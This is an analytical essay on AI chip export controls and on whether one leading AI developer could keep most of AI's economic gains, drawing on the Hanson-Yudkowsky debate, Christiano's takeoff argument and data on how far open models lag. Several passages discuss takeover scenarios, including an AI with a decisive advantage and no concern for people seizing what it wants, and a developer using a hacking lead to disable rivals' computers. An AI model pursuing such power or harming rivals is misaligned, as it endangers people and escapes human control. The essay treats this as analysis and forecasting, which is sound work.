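A government may want to deny some buyers a product that a company with market power would sell them at a high price. Chinese developers can obtain American AI chips in three ways: import them, buy them for a subsidiary abroad, or rent time on chips that someone else owns abroad. The United States eased its policy on imports in January 2026, when it began to consider licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In May it confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need a licence, according to another law firm, Greenberg Traurig.

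The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers renting. The Commerce Department describes its purpose in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main requirements:

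- A seller needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Linked data centres count as one.
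- Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence as well, unless the buyer or user qualifies as a company with US headquarters.

The threshold equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which would take roughly 70 years to repeat Grok 4's training run at 30% of peak speed. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for many ordinary uses without triggering the rule, but far too few to train a leading model.

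The harm from losing chips depends on how well other inputs can replace them. In the first section's formula, with equal weights, taking away 90% of one input cuts output by 82% if σ is 0.5 and by 57% if σ is 2. Better algorithms can also make up for missing chips. If they improved threefold a year, they would offset a 90% cut in about two years. But competitors with more chips would also be improving their algorithms, so the gap might not close.

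The cost to American chip companies is probably small for now. Nvidia's latest forecast already assumes no data-centre chip sales to China, and while chips are scarce, it can sell other buyers the chips that a data centre serving Chinese customers would have bought. Those buyers may pay slightly less as a result. Chip companies would lose more if supply caught up with demand.

Some of the rule's burden falls on countries it does not target. A Malaysian company that built a data centre for Chinese tenants has to get a licence or find new customers. It also needs a licence to buy more advanced chips, while an American cloud company nearby may be exempt. The rule therefore shifts some of the income from running data centres in these countries to US firms, whatever its effect on China.

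Chinese developers that cannot rent American chips have more reason to buy Chinese ones, even if they are worse, and the revenue would pay for improvements. How quickly this could reduce the economic rents from American chips depends on whether Chinese factories can get advanced memory and chip-making equipment, complementary inputs that other countries can withhold.

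## Whether one leading developer could keep most of the gains

The gains from AI now reach many companies and countries because no developer makes everything it needs and several developers sell similar models. Both conditions could change. If one developer's models improved themselves faster than rivals could copy them, that developer might do a large part of the world's work and keep most of the income.

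### The 2008 debate

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a shared blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind.

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools help its staff build better tools. It keeps its main improvements secret until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating any industry. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights,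 which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also listed conditions that keep the winner of a technology race from getting far ahead. One is that firms need inputs from each other, so the winner's suppliers gain too. Another is that information leaks, so rivals copy the best design. He thought futurists tend to forget this mutual dependence and imagine self-sufficient factories, colonies and AI projects, which he called "dreams of autarky".

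Yudkowsky agreed that nobody had taken over the world with computers. Even a modern computer sent back to 1950 would not have let its owner do so, because the industry relies on chip factories. He expected races to become less stable once a technology could make its own inputs and do its own research. If software minds ran 10,000 times as fast as people, a lead of 50 minutes would be worth almost a year of research. He distinguished three situations:

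- Progress is smooth, and no developer dominates even if nobody shares anything.
- Progress is steep, and one developer dominates unless developers share their advances.
- Progress has cliffs, and one discovery can put a developer out of reach even if everyone shared everything until then.

He put AI in the last group. Hanson asked where so many powerful discoveries would come from. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it a millionfold, and he thought even that was nowhere near enough to overpower the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that his argument did not need a takeover within a week and would still hold if the process took two years. Hanson said that in that case the world might notice after one year and have another year to stop it.

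Hanson and Yudkowsky each misjudged an important part of modern AI. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right design could produce human-level intelligence, but developers have made much progress by doing roughly that. Yudkowsky suspected that an ordinary desktop computer could run a mind about as capable as a person's. Leading developers instead spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing power, nearly all of it on chips that other companies make. Yudkowsky's mistake matters more for who gains, because developers depend on suppliers much more than he expected.

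### The argument from complementary inputs

Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil gave a newer version of Hanson's case in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They had worked at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Besiroglu compared talking about an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Mechanical power increased enormously, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities also changed, and growth depended on all of these changes. He and Erdil expect explosive growth from AI, but only as part of a similarly broad change.

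The comparison with the steam engine supports the claim that output needs many inputs. It is weaker evidence that no single company could provide those inputs, because AI can help design a railway or draft a contract, which a steam engine could not do.

The argument against a single winner has three premises:

1. The leading developer needs inputs that it does not make.
2. Rivals can buy or copy its methods before its lead becomes decisive.
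3. Suppliers of scarce inputs can raise their prices when the leader earns more.

If all three hold, suppliers and customers receive most of the gains. A leader could keep them only if it had no equally good rivals and no dominant supplier, as in the previous section's example of a $100 task.

### Could a leader supply itself?

The first premise is clearly true today. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A leader could try to buy its suppliers, but Nvidia earns far more than Anthropic. Nvidia's share price also includes the profits investors expect, so a buyer would pay for most of them in advance. Buying a supplier would be a bargain only if the developer knew about a coming breakthrough that investors had not noticed.

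A developer can also build its own version of an input. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes them as a challenge to Nvidia's former near-monopoly. Designing chips in-house can therefore increase competition in the chip market, but Google still needs memory, chip factories and chipmaking equipment.

*How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) adds that firms do better making an input themselves when it needs close coordination with their main work or when contracts are hard to write. Otherwise, buying from specialists is usually cheaper. AI could weaken this reason for firms to stay small if it made very large organisations easier to run, as in the model by Imas and colleagues where one firm of AI agents takes over a market.

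The strongest reply to the first premise is that AI may learn to provide the missing inputs. Software, chip designs and legal work could come first, since AI can produce them on existing computers. Chip factories and reorganised hospitals would take longer. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that self-sufficiency comes in degrees. A factory might make 99% of its own parts and still have to buy one expensive chip. If that chip is essential and only one company supplies it, that company can still charge a great deal.

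### How quickly rivals catch up

Training a leading model is expensive but copying it costs almost nothing, so some legal scholars see AI as a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. Goldstein and Salib disagree. They argue that a model as good as today's best will be cheap to train in six months, citing OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 as an example.

The growth rates from earlier sections give a rough estimate of how much compute a follower needs. If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, matching the leader's six-month-old model takes about 26% of the compute in the leader's current training run. If the 3× is replaced with MIRI's much faster estimate for catching up, 60× a year, it takes about 6%. Followers can also skip many of the failed experiments that led to the leader's model.

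Researchers usually measure how far behind a model is by looking up when a leading model first reached the same score. Epoch AI does this with an index of many benchmarks. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) does it for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the lag in hacking skills, as does the UK's AI Security Institute, whose estimate is reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

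| Follower | Behind the leading models by | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, estimate from October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight), 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo (open-weight), 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
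| Open-weight models, hacking skills | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Open-weight models, hacking skills | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |

The gap shows no clear trend over the past year, although Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted a slight widening up to May. The estimated lag also depends on how it is calculated. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to eight points on its index, but leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that average pace eight points would take about seven months.

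Mozilla found that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla campaigns for open software, and the forecast is unreliable because it depends on a small difference between two short trends.

The leaders are even closer to each other. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record from OpenAI on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 took it back 16 days later. The margins of error for the two scores overlap.

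### How methods spread

Many methods spread because developers publish them or staff change jobs. Google researchers published the Transformer design in 2017. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which is now one of OpenAI's main competitors. Newer ideas have spread despite secrecy. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its own, R1, in January 2025, and a Google reasoning model held the record by the end of March.

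Open models took longer to match the leading models' usefulness than their benchmark scores. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. But they consider two open models from 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding tasks that raised Anthropic's revenue to more than $65 billion a year.

A rival can catch up more cheaply by distillation, which means training its model on the leader's outputs. This works even if the two models have different designs, because one only has to learn from the other's answers. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected AI systems to differ so much in design that they could hardly exchange what they had learned, and developers do still train most new models from scratch. Because distillation requires a leader to learn from, it can keep a rival only a few months behind but cannot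 put it in front. The leader can also make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts or hiding its model's reasoning.

A lead of a few months can still be very profitable. Suppose a finished report is worth $100 to a customer. The newest model completes 90% of reports, and an open model completes 80% at a cost of $5 per attempt. The leader can charge at most $15 per attempt, because above that price the open model is the better deal. If the open model could not write these reports at all, the leader could charge up to $90. Fast copying therefore protects customers well when new models are slightly better at old tasks, but poorly when they do something no earlier model could.

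### When a lead could compound

A constant lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability if progress speeds up. Suppose rivals copy everything the leader does after a four-month delay. If the leader's algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, it gets about 1.4 times as much from each chip as rivals do. At 100× a year, it gets 4.6 times as much. The table also shows what share of the world's AI work the leader could do with 15% of the chips, the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

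| Growth in the leader's efficiency per year | Lead with a 4-month delay | Share of AI work | Lead with a 12-month delay | Share of AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.4× | 20% | 3× | 35% |
| 9× | 2.1× | 27% | 9× | 61% |
| 100× | 4.6× | 45% | 100× | 95% |

At today's pace of progress, a leader with 15% of the chips could not come close to supplying the whole market, however good its models were. Demand for AI output is also growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, according to Epoch AI, so customers the leader cannot serve will pay its rivals. One developer would get nearly all the gains only if progress were very fast and rivals were slow to copy it.

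The delay could shorten or lengthen. Rivals could use their own AI to copy faster. But if copying depends on people changing jobs or on papers being published, it may take as long as it does now while the leader's research accelerates. If rivals could not copy at all, and their efficiency grew 3× a year while the leader's grew 9×, the leader's advantage would triple every year.

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains why such a lead might appear before the rest of the economy has changed much. He expects AI to automate AI research earlier than most other work, so by the time AI could readily do 20% of the world's tasks, it could already do more than 20% of AI research. He gave about a 50% chance that AI would then go from 20% to all cognitive tasks in under three years. Whether the research keeps accelerating depends on the conditions discussed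 in the section on AI research, including how well extra researchers can make up for scarce experiments.

A large enough lead would also weaken the third premise, that suppliers can raise their prices. Anthropic's suppliers recently took most of its extra revenue, but at a time when its rivals could use the same chips about as well. Suppose rivals earn $2 from an hour of chip time while the leader, with its 4.6× advantage, earns $9.20. As long as rivals buy some of the chips and everyone pays the same price, that price stays near $2 and the leader keeps about $7.20. A dominant chipmaker could demand more by negotiating with the leader separately.

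Even if one developer kept most of the gains, some of its suppliers might benefit because they own part of it. Amazon and Google sell computing power to Anthropic and own stakes in it, as Microsoft does with OpenAI. Hanson suggested a similar arrangement in 2008, in which competitors could hold shares in each other to reduce their losses if a rival won the race.

### Keeping the best model private

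A leader could slow copying by using its best model only for its own research, as UberTool would, because rivals cannot distil a model without seeing its answers. The lags in the first table are also measured only on models that outsiders can test. If a developer uses a new model for three months before releasing it, its true lead is three months longer than the published lag.

Withholding every model would be very expensive, because a developer such as Anthropic would then depend entirely on investors to pay for its compute. Selling an older model while keeping the newest for internal use is more practical. Yudkowsky described a similar case in 2008, in which an AI finds a service with almost unlimited demand, rents a huge amount of computing power, and needs only half of it to cover its costs. Charging a very high price, such as the one Anthropic announced for Mythos, is a milder way to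 limit access.

One of Goldstein and Salib's arguments against monopoly also suggests that a developer could more easily withhold its best model from customers. They say developers no longer need many users to supply training data, because models now improve mainly by practising in simulated environments. This removes an advantage of having the most customers, but it also means a developer loses less by withholding its best model. The main cost is lost revenue, which grows if a rival releases an equally good model first.

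### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

How much time everyone else has to respond also depends on how abruptly the economy changes. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed testing this by whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and he predicted that it would. A four-year doubling requires average growth of 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody will build it first, and it will already have a large effect on the economy.

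History has few exceptions to Christiano's pattern. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are very rough, but the Industrial Revolution fits the pattern.

The economy could pass the test and still change abruptly. Suppose AI can replace people completely, its output triples every year, and human output grows 2% a year. Four years before AI's output matches human output, it is only about 1% as large. World output doubles over those four years, with most of the increase in the last one, and doubles again the following year. This passes the test, but anyone watching the economy would have had little warning. The test also doesn't measure who gains, since a gradual acceleration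 could take place mostly inside one large firm.

In a discussion with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky rejected the prediction and said he expected world output to stay on its usual trend until an abrupt break. He argued that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was one that almost did, but it was of little practical use. He added that chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment behind human intelligence but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers improve AI specifically to make it useful.

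Yudkowsky's case rests partly on complementary inputs. He pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that regulators and trials took up the rest of the time. Better AI might therefore hardly raise output until it could get around such obstacles. The growth of AI revenue since 2021 is some evidence against this view, because imperfect models have earned a lot of money. It does not rule out a sudden jump in output later, since current AI sales are small compared with the world economy.

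### Power without a large market share

A technology can give a military advantage out of proportion to its effect on world output, which Christiano treated as a rough guide to AI's other effects, including military ones. The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and the military advantage they gave it had little to do with their share of the economy. A developer with a small share of the market but a few months' lead in hacking might be able to disable a rival's computers. The developer's need to buy chips would do little to protect its rivals if the damage took days and new chips took years to make.

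Hanson warned that expecting a winner-take-all contest could help cause one. If enough people believe the winner will take everything, they stop trading and sharing, which makes the leader harder to catch. He preferred that companies seek ordinary profits and depend on each other. Yudkowsky thought an AI with a decisive advantage and no concern for people would have no reason to trade, because it could gain far more by taking what it wanted.

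A government could also take control of a leading developer. Carl Shulman, who contributed to the 2008 debate, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a company under private control. After a takeover, the government would decide who received the gains, and the developer's shareholders might keep little, however large its lead.

### What to watch

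Several measurements would help to show which view is closer to the truth:

| Measurement | Would support Hanson | Would support Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' lag | Stays at a few months or shrinks as research accelerates | Lengthens as research accelerates |
| Suppliers' share of the leader's revenue | Stays high or rises | Falls while the leader's output grows |
| Price of the leader's best model | Drops when rivals catch up | Stays far above cost for years |
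| Time between finishing a model and selling it | Weeks | Many months, with heavy internal use |
| Speed of research at different developers | Rises at about the same rate | Rises at one developer only |

The evidence in the second row currently favours Hanson, because compute and infrastructure took a larger share of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The evidence in the first row favours him only slightly, because most of the lags were measured on benchmarks where distilled models do unusually well.

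World output is less useful as an early sign, because Yudkowsky expects it to look normal until very late. The signs in the last two rows would give more warning, but outsiders can rarely observe them. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace relied on access to the company's internal data. Similar estimates for several developers at once, including their unreleased models, would show whether one of them was starting to pull ahead of the others.
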